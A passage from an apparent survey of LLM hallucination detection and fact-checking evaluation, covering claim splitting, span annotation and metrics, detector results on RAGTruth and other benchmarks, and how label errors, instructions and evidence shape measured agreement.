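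| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.642 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even on the easiest stories. The same model scored 0.688 on those stories and 0.586 on the hardest when it read the whole text, which is good evidence that splitting the text into claims removed information about order. But whole-text checking was also weak, and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were close to chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model reading the whole text may do considerably better. A better model would not help FActScore much, because each claim is true on its own.

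Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates descriptive facts from events, then checks each one and whether the events are in the right order. They report that it beats existing small-unit methods by more than 8%. If that means 8 points above AlignScore, DoveScore would score about 0.65, roughly level with GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, but with the advantage of pointing to particular facts or events.

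Each of these repairs restores one kind of link. Grouping claims by person catches mixed identities, and checking order catches rearranged events, but neither would catch a false cause. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the second does not cause the first.

Checking the full claim again after checking its parts could catch any of these errors. Dey and Collomosse found that this recovered about half of the accuracy their fixed questions had lost. They then added a second safeguard against conclusions pieced together from documents about different events. An NLI model compares the full claim with every three-sentence stretch of the evidence, and a fixed rule keeps or overturns the verdict based on the strongest support and contradiction found. This improved accuracy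 in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, although only three of the gains were statistically clear. Because each comparison covers only three consecutive sentences, the safeguard could also reject a true claim whose evidence is scattered across a document.

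## Marking the exact words that are wrong

A checker that marks words in the original response needs no extractor, so nothing gets lost or reworded before the check. But it has to identify where each error begins and ends, and people often disagree about that.

In Tarnow's biography, the only error is the founding year, 1958. Three careful annotators could mark it in three ways:

| Marked words | Characters | Reason |
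| --- | --- | --- |
| "1958" | 4 | An editor would replace only the year |
| "in 1958" | 7 | Deleting the whole phrase leaves a correct sentence |
| "founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958" | 36 | This is the full statement that the encyclopedia contradicts |

All three annotators found the same error and would agree completely if they were labelling sentences. But the first and third markings share only 4 of 36 characters.

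### How people marked RAGTruth and Mu-SHROOM

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used set of marked responses. It contains 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, that answer questions from retrieved passages, describe a business from structured data, or summarize news. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field saw the source and all six responses on one page. They marked the unsupported words, then classed each mark as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. They counted information missing from the source as a hallucination even if it might be true, but an extra label lets users treat such cases separately.

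Two annotators labeled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. Their agreement was 91.8% on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. About 43% of the responses contained a hallucination, and if both annotators flagged responses at that rate, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83. The span figure is harder to interpret because the main text gives no rule for when two spans count as agreeing.

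Even when an error is clear, annotators have to choose which words to mark. In an example from RAGTruth, a passage says that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the model wrote "highest 75%". The annotation covers both words, although changing either one would correct the sentence. In another example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 but says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both parts come from the passage and only their combination is wrong, so the annotation covers eleven words.

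Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 dataset in 14 languages, covers questions that models answered without a supplied source. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mu-SHROOM's creators wrote questions about selected Wikipedia pages and kept fluent answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Several annotators then marked each answer, using any Wikipedia page they liked. For every token, the dataset records the share of annotators who marked it and the majority's verdict.

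Agreement on the Chinese part was very low. Liu and colleagues calculated that pairs of annotators made the same decision about a token at an average rate of 0.462, whereas tossing a coin for each token would give 0.5. Agreement can fall below that level if some annotators mark most of an answer and others mark very little. In one answer, the majority's marks covered two of the three characters in the Chinese word for "producer", although the man was a producer. Annotators also treated percent signs and brackets inconsistently.

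Liu and colleagues then asked 40 people to rewrite the same 150 answers until they were correct, and treated every deleted token as marked. Agreement rose to 0.756. Writing a correct sentence may force people to decide what is wrong with the old one. But the rewriters also had better tools, either Google or GPT-4o, so the increase can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

The rewriters deleted an average of 269 tokens by majority decision, compared with 195 marked by the original annotators. They may not have found more errors, because correcting one error can require deleting other text. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. A rewriter replaced the film with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of the first film but not of the second.

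### Three ways to score a mark

Let P be the set of characters that a detector marks and G the set that an annotator marks. The common metrics are:

- **Exact span F1.** A predicted span counts as correct only if it begins and ends exactly where an annotated span does. F1 then combines precision and recall over whole spans.
- **Character F1.** Precision is |P ∩ G| / |P| and recall is |P ∩ G| / |G|, which gives F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).
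- **Intersection over union (IoU).** This is |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked.

Suppose a detector marks "in 1958". Its scores depend on which annotator supplied the reference marking:

| Metric | Annotator marked "1958" | Annotator marked "founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character precision | 4/7 = 0.57 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
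| Character recall | 4/4 = 1.00 | 7/36 = 0.19 |
| Character F1 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 14/43 = 0.33 |
| IoU | 4/7 = 0.57 | 7/36 = 0.19 |

For a single response, character F1 and IoU rank predictions in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower than F1 unless the predicted and annotated spans match exactly or don't overlap at all.

RAGTruth uses character-level F1, which gives long errors more weight. If a response contained one 36-character error and one 4-character error, a detector that found only the long one would have 90% recall. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) converts RAGTruth's labels to tokens so that long words don't count more than short ones, but errors with more words still count more.

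Short errors also make the score unstable. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, warn that moving a boundary by one token can reduce F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. When they trained a detector, they accepted any answer with an F1 above a threshold such as 0.6, partly to avoid fitting noise in the annotations. At a threshold of 0.6, "in 1958" would be accepted if scored against the first annotator's marking in the table, but not against the second's.

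### One set of marks, many scores

The unit of annotation can change the score as much as the metric does. In their review of benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the matching metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00. Scores can differ this way because sentence-level annotation removes disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Every marking of Tarnow's date, for example, selects the same sentence.

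They then measured how much annotators differed on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about eleven per answer. They looked at pairs of annotators who had both marked something in the same answer but whose marks differed. In 22% of these pairs, one person's marks lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate spans. These pairs probably disagreed about how much text to mark around an error they had both found.

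To see how such differences affect the metrics, Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator as if that person were a detector. They built two references from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of them marked, and the union reference contains the characters that any of them marked. They also tested a "detector" that marked a single character inside each annotated span.

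| Metric | Person against majority | Person against union | One character per span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Exact span F1 fell sharply when the reference was widened to the union of many people's marks, because that union rarely has the same boundaries as one person's marks. Even against the majority's marks, a person reached a character F1 of only 0.65, so a detector is unlikely to score near 1 on this dataset.

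Belikova and Rykov proposed the last metric in the table, Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span. Its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one predicted span, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. The prediction "in 1958" scores 1 against the 36-character marking and 0 against "1958", because the word "in" lies outside the shorter marking. Character F1 gives the same prediction a higher score against "1958" than against the 36-character marking.

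The rise from 0.41 to 0.75 follows from this definition, since more marks fit inside a wider reference, so it doesn't show that the new metric better reflects what a reader would find useful. The metric's main weakness, shown in the last column, is that marking one character in each annotated span gets a perfect score, even though this covered only 3% of the annotated text on average. For example, a detector that marked only the "9" in "1958" would get full credit. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU.

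The metric is also too strict in some cases. A detector that marks a wrong year and the space before it gets no credit if the annotator marked only the year, even though the extra space makes no difference to an editor.

### How a detector marks tokens

LettuceDetect, a small open-source detector that Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained on RAGTruth, works as follows:

1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
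2. ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and does not generate any, estimates the probability that each answer token is hallucinated.
3. The program marks every token with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into a span.

If "in" had a probability of 0.2 and "1958" had 0.9, LettuceDetect would mark only the year. If "in" had 0.6, it would mark "in 1958". A small change in the probability of "in" can move the boundary of the marked text even when the probability of "1958" stays the same.

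The larger version has 396 million parameters. The system can check 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic.

When used as detectors, larger language models usually quote the wrong words in a response instead of scoring each token. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and prompted GPT-4 Turbo to do this. The table compares detectors on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. Scores in the first three columns are calculated over characters, and the last column shows F1 for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination.

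| Detector | Precision | Recall | Character F1 | Response F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 | not reported |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 | not reported |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 84.7 |
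| SOPO 4B | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 84.8 |

The best character F1, 63.3, comes from the October 2026 paper by Dong and colleagues. They trained the fine-tuned Qwen3 model in the row above further by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on character F1. When the model made a mistake, a larger model often commented on its reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer. This training raised character F1 by 4.6 points but response F1 by only 0.1, so two detectors can be about equally good at recognizing faulty responses but differ in how well they locate the errors.

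GPT-5 covered more of the annotated characters than any other detector in the table, but more than two thirds of the characters it marked were outside the annotations. Some of these must be false alarms, but others may belong to extra words around a real error or to real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotations leave out a substantial number of errors. A detector trained on RAGTruth also has an advantage over a prompted model, because it can learn where the annotators usually start and end the spans they mark.

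Results on other datasets suggest that trained detectors do rely on such habits, or at least on familiar kinds of text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines nine human-annotated test sets covering six tasks. LettuceDetect had a token F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth's questions but only 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, which they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.60 on the questions and 0.53 on the biographies. Averaged over the six tasks, the fine-tuned Llama detector scored highest, at 0.52, followed by GPT-5-mini at 0.50 and LettuceDetect at 0.48.

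The ranking changed when Huang and Lane converted the marks into sentence verdicts, counting a sentence as flagged if it contained any marked words. GPT-5-mini then scored highest at 0.69, and both trained detectors scored 0.64. GPT-5-mini was apparently better at finding the faulty sentence but worse at matching the annotated words within it.

The share of wrong words in a dataset also affects these scores. Annotators marked 4% of the words in RAGTruth's answers to questions as wrong, but 47% of the words in an older set of summaries. PsiloQA, a detector trained on synthetic errors, tends to mark too many words. It scored 0.07 on the first set and 0.55 on the second, where marking every word would score roughly 0.6.

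The scores in *SHAM-Bench* cannot be compared directly with those in the table above. The fine-tuned Llama detector scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions there, while Niu and colleagues reported 58.2 for the same task. Counting tokens instead of characters is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference may arise because Huang and Lane averaged scores over responses and gave full marks for leaving a clean response unmarked. That would raise scores considerably on this task, because about 82% of the test answers contain no hallucination.

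For some purposes, the exact boundaries of the marked spans hardly matter. Niu and colleagues used their Llama detector to choose between answers from two error-prone models. Picking an answer at random gave a hallucinated one 52% of the time, and picking the one with fewer marked spans reduced this to 41%. Accepting only answers with no marked spans reduced it to 19%, but this left 122 of the 450 prompts without an answer, and the remaining prompts may have been easier.

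### What marks show and what claims show

Marking the wrong words in the original text preserves the links between claims, which can be lost when the text is split into separate claims. For example, an annotator can mark the word "because" as wrong in Chiang and Lee's sentence that explains Tokyo's population by the height of Mount Fuji.

Marking a phrase shows where an error is but doesn't explain it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that a company was "ordered by the police to cease operations", when the police had let it continue. A reader who sees the whole phrase marked might conclude that someone other than the police gave the order. An extracted claim can be similarly unclear. "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" could be wrong about the company, the police or the order. This is partly why their benchmark describes each error in free text.

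Marking a span also doesn't identify the evidence against it. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that RAGTruth doesn't link its marked spans to the relevant parts of the source. An editor who sees "1958" marked still has to find the correct year. Datasets of claims can also lack links to evidence, but JSFactCheckBench includes the passage that supports or refutes a claim.

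Some errors have no wrong words to mark. Another summary discussed by Peisakhovsky and colleagues gives July 16, 1969 as the date when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin took part in Apollo 11 and landed on the Moon. The mission launched on that date, but the landing came four days later. Marking the date would suggest that the launch date was wrong, and marking "landed on the Moon" would suggest that they never landed. An extractor could write the claim "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969", which is clearly false.

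Errors spread over several sentences are even harder to mark. In the biography that merged two men named Dick Hanley, an annotator could mark the birth year, the death year or both, but marking both doesn't show that the years belong to different men. In a story that tells true events in the wrong order, an annotator may have no good reason to mark one event rather than another. An extractor can capture this error in a claim such as "Amy went out with John before Mike was violent" if it compares sentences instead of handling them one at a time.

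Neither method can flag an omission. If the encyclopedia also named a co-founder of the herbarium, the sentence about Tarnow founding it would be misleading, but an annotator could mark only "She" or "founded", and both words are accurate. Claims extracted from the biography wouldn't mention the co-founder either. Liu and colleagues found no clear case of a rewriter correcting a hallucination only by adding words. But they had asked the rewriters to correct false information and keep the original structure, so the rewriters had little reason to look for omissions.

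Marking the wrong words also doesn't give a count of correct statements, so it can't be used to calculate factual precision. The share of words marked is a poor substitute because it depends on where annotators start and end each mark. In Tarnow's 25-word biography, the share is 4% if an annotator marks only the year and 24% if they mark the full statement. Niu and colleagues instead count marked spans per hundred words, and found 0.06 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for the smallest Llama 2 model when answering questions. That measure ignores the length of each span, but it counts an error twice if an annotator marks it in two pieces.

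## How label errors and judging conditions change measured agreement

A checker's score measures its agreement with a set of labels, so it drops when either the checker or the label is wrong. The score also depends on the evidence, the date, the text around the claim and the instructions the checker was given.

### What 7% wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, each labelled supported or unsupported, and 70 of the labels are wrong. A perfect checker disagrees with those 70 labels, so it scores 93%. A checker that scores 95% must repeat some of the annotators' mistakes.

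For an imperfect checker, let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *E* the share of claims that the checker misjudges, and *m* the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, a checker and a label that are both wrong agree with each other, so

measured accuracy = 1 − e − E + 2m.

If label errors and checker errors are independent, the share of claims where both the label and the checker are wrong is m = eE, where e is the label error rate and E is the checker's error rate. The gap between two checkers' measured agreement is then their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 7% of labels wrong, a one-point lead shrinks to 0.86 points. The better checker still scores higher on average, but chance can reverse a lead that small.

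The order reverses more reliably when one checker shares more of the annotators' mistakes:

| Checker | Claims misjudged | Misjudged claims whose label is also wrong | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 93% |
| A | 50 | 5 | 95% | 89% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 94% | 91% |

Checker B is worse than A but appears two points better. This could happen if B was trained on labels from the same annotators, or if it tends to accept the same loose paraphrases they did.

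### Rechecking 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks

A 7% label error rate is realistic. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and another 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) among 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item pairs a statement with a document and a label. Eleven of the benchmarks belong to LLM-AggreFact, the collection used in MiniCheck's splitting test. The others are SciFact, Hover (whose statements combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (which includes tables and other structured data).

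Before looking for errors, the researchers had a language model remove statements that nobody could verify on their own, and they dropped statements copied nearly word for word from the document. They then searched for doubtful labels in four steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the label on 40% of the items.
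2. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as three separate judges, tested whether each explanation covered the whole statement, fitted its verdict and reasoned soundly. This left 344 items.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining explanation and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.
4. If both found it correct and not debatable, they changed the label (117 items). If both found it wrong and not debatable, they kept the label (68 items). They classed the other 159 as ambiguous.

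The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the group reviewed many of the disagreements again to separate mistakes from ambiguity. This produced ClearFacts, a dataset of 1,590 items with corrected labels, and GrayFacts, a dataset of the 159 ambiguous items.

Seo and colleagues sorted nearly all the ambiguous items into four kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the document gives | What the statement adds or changes |
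| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual | 38% | A description of a fashion photographer called Richardson | His name is Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company deleted a tweet and called it a joke that meant no offence | The company apologized |
| Knowledge | 20% | A table of a language's consonants in phonetic symbols | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10% | American men weigh 197.9 pounds on average | They weigh around 198 pounds |

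Judging one item can involve several kinds of reasoning. For example, the judgment of a statement about football may depend on whether "United" and "Red Devils" are the same club, which a reader might already know or infer from context.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered the statements and balanced the labels, and people read only a fifth of the items. The original benchmarks probably contain more unclear statements, since the filter removed about 42% of the candidates. In a separate test, the filter rejected 85 of 100 statements from RAGTruth but only 6 of 100 from the Reveal benchmark. Many of the rejected statements had lost their context, such as one that gave a four-star rating without naming the business. The filter was deliberately strict, so these counts overstate how many statements are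 unclear.

### How the ranking changed

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the order of the checkers. These are the macro-F1 scores of the top five of nine, with ranks in brackets:

| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
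| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck fell from second place on the original labels to fifth on ClearFacts, going from less than a point ahead of o1 to four points behind it. ClearFacts introduced both changes at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

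The scores on GrayFacts are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because the source benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, but the way items were selected is probably a larger cause. An item could enter GrayFacts only if one of the four models had rejected its label, so any checker that judges as those models do will also contradict the label. MiniCheck's higher score there may only mean that it judges less like those models.

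Agreement between two checkers avoids this problem because it needs no labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. On GrayFacts, o1 judged about 86% of the items to be supported and Claude about 56%. At those rates they would agree on 54% of items by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.33.

### Worked examples and multi-step reasoning

The models in that ranking received instructions but no examples. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt, three for each verdict, improved all but one of the twelve general-purpose models that Seo and colleagues tested. The best, o1, rose from 85.4 to 88.7. The choice of examples mattered little. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets, compared with 83.3 without examples.

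The examples may have helped partly by showing the models how strict to be. o1 accepted about 60% of the GrayFacts items with examples and 86% without them. Comparing a trained checker with a general model that was given no examples therefore understates what the general model can do.

MiniCheck's remaining disadvantage was mostly in multi-step reasoning. It trailed o1 prompted with examples by 4 points on the LLM-AggreFact items, 11 on Hover and 18 on CoverBench. To narrow the gap, Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 training examples. They used a model to take a fact from one Wikipedia article, generate a question about it and answer the question from another article. After repeating this process, the model combined the facts into a statement. The researchers made some statements unsupported by removing a supporting article or altering a detail. ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model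 trained on these examples and existing data, scored 84.3 on Hover and 67.9 on CoverBench, compared with 76.8 and 60.0 for MiniCheck.

### Does relabelling with models favour models?

People inspected only items where a model's verdict differed from the original label, so every correction moved a label towards a model's verdict. If all four models made the same mistake as the original annotators, the label stayed wrong. Judging by the dataset's counts before and after, most of the 117 corrections (roughly 70 or more) changed a label from unsupported to supported.

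Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias. But the general-purpose models they ranked used the same prompt, which accepts a statement that the document strongly implies. These models' scores rose by 8 to 13 points after the cleaning, and MiniCheck's rose by just under 8. Worked examples made o1 stricter, and it gained 6 points on the LLM-AggreFact items with them, compared with 8 without. This pattern fits a bias towards checkers as lenient as the four models, although better checkers would also gain from better labels.

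The human readers were a safeguard, since they rejected 68 of the models' explanations outright, but they were not independent of the models. They read the explanation before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. A fairer test would have people relabel a random sample, including undisputed items, without seeing any model's answer.

Later results suggest that ClearFacts still contains wrong labels. *TriQua* tested five newer open models on it, and the best scored 87.6 without splitting, about the same as o1 with examples. The five models rejected 19% to 27% of the items labelled supported but accepted only 2% to 6% of those labelled unsupported.

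When the best of them, a Qwen3.5 model, split the statements into triplets with qualifiers such as dates, its score fell to 83.5, mainly because it rejected more items labeled as supported. The researchers examined 50 of these items that the model had accepted when it checked the statement whole. In 23, the original statement or its label was flawed, for example because the statement claimed too much. In 20, the split check was too strict. Splitting therefore lowered the score in some cases where it had found a real problem. The sample includes only items where splitting made agreement with the label worse, and the system's own developers judged them, so it can't show how much of the four-point fall came from bad labels.

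### A benchmark with deliberate label errors

The bias is much easier to see when a model writes all the labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a study of what a hallucination benchmark needs. They list seven properties: natural hallucinations, test labels verified by people, long source documents, training labels with realistic errors, both contradicted and unverifiable content, answers from several models, and several subject areas. None of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed had all seven.

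Their own benchmark, Trivia+, contains 3,224 answers from three models to questions about supplied documents averaging 9,300 characters. To find more hallucinations, they chose questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the known answer. Eighteen trained annotators labelled the sentences, each of which received two to six votes, and they used the strict rule to turn the votes into a label for each answer. About 35% of the answers were hallucinated.

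Natural hallucinations were much harder to detect than deliberately generated ones. A fine-tuned Mistral model reached an F1 of 99.6 on HaluEval, in which a model wrote wrong answers on purpose, but only 66.3 on the natural hallucinations in Trivia+. Every checker's F1 was also 9 to 23 points lower on documents over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000.

Chen and colleagues then scored the same checkers against labels with different kinds of error:

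| Checker | Human labels | Labels from a language model | Dissenting annotators' labels | Random errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 69.4 | not tested | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| The same with three examples | 69.2 | 92.9 | 68.2 | 61.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 67.5 | 76.3 | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| Claude with an optimized prompt | 67.0 | 91.2 | 66.4 | 60.7 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 66.3 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 62.0 |

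The language model's labels matched the human labels on only 74.9% of the answers, but Claude prompted with three examples had an F1 of 92.9 against the model's labels, compared with 69.2 against the human ones. Claude with the plain prompt probably wrote the model's labels, because its accuracy is also exactly 74.9% and no score is given for it against those labels. If so, the 92.9 mostly measures how consistently Claude labels the same answers under slightly different prompts.

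In each of the last two columns, 15% of the labels are wrong. The errors in one column come from annotators who disagreed with the final label, and those in the other are random. Random errors lowered every score and moved the fine-tuned model from last to first, but the gaps between models are too small to mean much.

The dissenting annotators' errors barely changed the scores. The plain prompt's measured accuracy fell from 74.9% to 72.4%, whereas the formula from the 1,000-claim example predicts a fall to 67.4% if errors are random, close to the 66.4% measured with random errors. The smaller drop implies that Claude was wrong on about 42% of the answers with wrong labels, compared with 25% of all answers. Claude and the annotators tended to make mistakes on the same difficult answers, so a benchmark can contain many bad labels without producing suspiciously low scores.

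Errors in the training labels lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 by 2 to 3 points. They made little difference to the prompted models, which saw only a few examples. In these results, random errors lowered F1 as much as realistic ones did, although Chen and colleagues single out realistic errors as especially harmful to training.

The human labels also contain errors. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. If three such annotators made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues later removed the weakest annotators, which should have raised accuracy further, but agreement among three votes was still only moderate (kappa = 0.46).

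### One sentence in the instructions

A checker can also disagree with correct labels because it applies a different definition. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, people labelled 900 short answers as factually correct or hallucinated. Seven language models judged the same answers against brief reference answers, under two instructions. The first defined a hallucination as anything the reference did not support, and the second counted only contradictions and false details.

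GPT-5.4's kappa with people ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 under the first instruction, depending on which model wrote the answers, and from 0.62 to 0.78 under the second. In the worst case under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that people considered correct, usually because the answers included true details that were not in the reference. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, apparently because it applied the first instruction more loosely. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, agreed less with people under the second instruction on two of the three sets of answers because it began to miss most hallucinations.

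Splitting the answers would not have solved this, because the added detail would become a separate claim that the reference still wouldn't support. Researchers who use a model to label a new benchmark need to check its labels against some human ones first. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), in which an automatic labeller failed on one dataset, recommends also comparing the accuracy that the labels imply with published figures. It also found that the ranking of detectors changed with the family of models that wrote the text.

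### Claims that answer the question

Even with reliable labels, an average over all claims can hide the most serious errors. JSFactCheckBench, for which three professionals labelled every claim, also records each claim's role. For example, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it normally costs money answers it, while a claim about hospital charges is supplementary.

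Niwa and colleagues tested six models on 1,738 claims: four open Japanese models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received a claim and the page that the annotators had relied on. The table gives accuracy:

| Model | Claims that answer the question (460) | Supplementary claims (1,142) | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 64.8% |
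| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 64.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |

All six were 4 to 12 points less accurate on the claims that answer the question, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them (Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Japanese and Sonnet 5). The two groups of claims have nearly the same mix of labels, so prevalence doesn't explain the gap. The questions came from misleading posts on social media, so the claims that answer them may concern the most disputed facts.

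The overall score gives every claim the same weight, so supplementary claims account for 66% of it and direct answers only 26%. Sonnet 5 ranks first overall, half a point ahead of GPT-5.1, but trails it by nearly 4 points on direct answers. If the two groups counted equally, GPT-5.1 would lead by 72.7% to 72.0%. Splitting a response into smaller claims can increase the imbalance, since a long aside then yields more claims while the direct answer may still yield only one.

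### Evidence, surrounding text and dates

Niwa and colleagues also varied what the models read. They compared no evidence, the exact passage that had settled the label, a 6,000-character section of the page around it, and short extracts from up to ten pages, one of which contained the passage. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | No evidence | Passage | Page | Up to ten pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
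| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 44.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 49.0 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 46.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 62.2 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 48.5 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |

When given the right passage, the models scored within 8 points of each other. When they had to choose among pages, the range grew to 25 points. Going from one page to ten barely lowered the commercial models' scores, but the open models lost 5 to 11 points. A benchmark that supplies only the right passage would not show this difference. A deployed system has an even harder task, because its search may not return the right page at all.

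Adding the question and the full response had an even larger effect on the open models, whose scores fell from 67–75 with the passage and the date to 33–37. GPT-5.1 fell from 77.6 to 71.4 and Sonnet 5 from 76.1 to 75.0. The share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim and not to treat the response as evidence. Context can restore information that a claim lost when the response was split, but a small checker may treat the surrounding response as evidence.

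The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a government revises a tax rule. Niwa and colleagues therefore tied each label to a reference time, usually the day they collected the evidence. Telling the models this date changed macro-F1 by at most 6 points, a gain for Llama-3.1-Swallow when it chose among pages. Qwen3-Swallow lost 3 points when given the passage. The change was significant for three of the four open models with at least some forms of evidence, but not for LLM-jp-4 or the commercial models.

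Correct labels without a reference time gradually become wrong as facts change. For example, a checker that searches the web after a tax rule has changed may judge a claim correctly and still disagree with the older label.

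## Mistakes that model-based checkers make

Model-based checkers are usually instructed to judge each claim by the reference alone, but many use knowledge from their training as well. They also misread references, judge a claim by only part of its content, and make more mistakes on one model's text than on another's.

### Relying on the checker's own knowledge

In their prompt, Hu and colleagues told the RefChecker models not to use their own knowledge. Claude 2, a model from 2023, still had an F1 below 20% for the verdict "unverifiable", which applies to claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Of 2,622 unverifiable triplets, it labelled 226 correctly, 1,830 as contradicted and 566 as supported.

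A filter that lets through only supported claims would have missed only the 566 claims, or 22%. But an editor would have seen hundreds of claims marked as false when the reference neither supports nor contradicts them.

Hu and colleagues tested whether Claude 2 was drawing on its own knowledge by masking the deciding words in the reference, which made "unverifiable" the correct verdict. The table shows how often three checkers gave that verdict. The ranges cover triplets from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

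| Checker | Supplied document | Retrieved passages | Reference for questions answered from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 53–56% | 28–35% | 40–43% |
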